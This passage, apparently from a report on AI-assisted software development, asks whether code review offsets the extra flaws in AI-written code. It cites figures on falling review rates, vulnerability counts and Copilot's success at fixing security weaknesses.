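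The increase from month to month is also hard to interpret, because developers were using more AI, more of them were using agents that sign their work, and people were finding more vulnerabilities of every kind. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* shows that the number published each month had been rising since 2017 and began to rise faster in October 2022, before AI coding tools were widespread. The number published also depends partly on how hard people are looking, and AI models later began to hunt for bugs. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* describes a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which 21 organisations reported about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record.

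### Could review close the gap?

Code review happens in the field but not in the experiments, which might explain why a company's revert rate can stay steady even if its developers accept more errors. But review fully makes up for the extra errors only if reviewers catch a larger share of the flaws in assisted code. Suppose developers with an assistant write 1.5 times as many flaws per change as those without one. If reviewers catch half the flaws in both groups' work, the assisted group still ships 1.5 times as many. For both groups to ship the same number, reviewers would have to catch two-thirds of the assisted group's flaws and half of the other group's.

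At the company that doubled its output, the share of changes that a colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers gave AI-labelled changes at least as much attention as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-labelled changes were about as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to approve.

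Public projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Their members reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source changes that people made with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than its core members did. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of the 239 people surveyed said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

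Less thorough review matters if reviewers were catching serious flaws. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used software that recognises AI-written code to examine 1,000 leading GitHub projects and more than 7,000 changes linked to published vulnerabilities. Flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files where human review was shallow. This is a correlation, and the software can confuse human-written and AI-written code, but it suggests that review had been useful.

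Automated review could make up for some of the loss. At the company, the share of changes that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and the tests of AI reviewers on real bugs suggest that such tools find many that people miss. Someone or something must still fix the bugs that are found. Fu and colleagues asked Copilot's chat assistant to fix 295 weaknesses in code that Copilot had written. It fixed 19% with the built-in fix command, 32% when they asked whether the code had a security weakness, and 55.5% when they pasted in warnings from static analysis tools. Nearly half of the weaknesses remained even with those warnings, and the test did not include flaws that the tools had missed.
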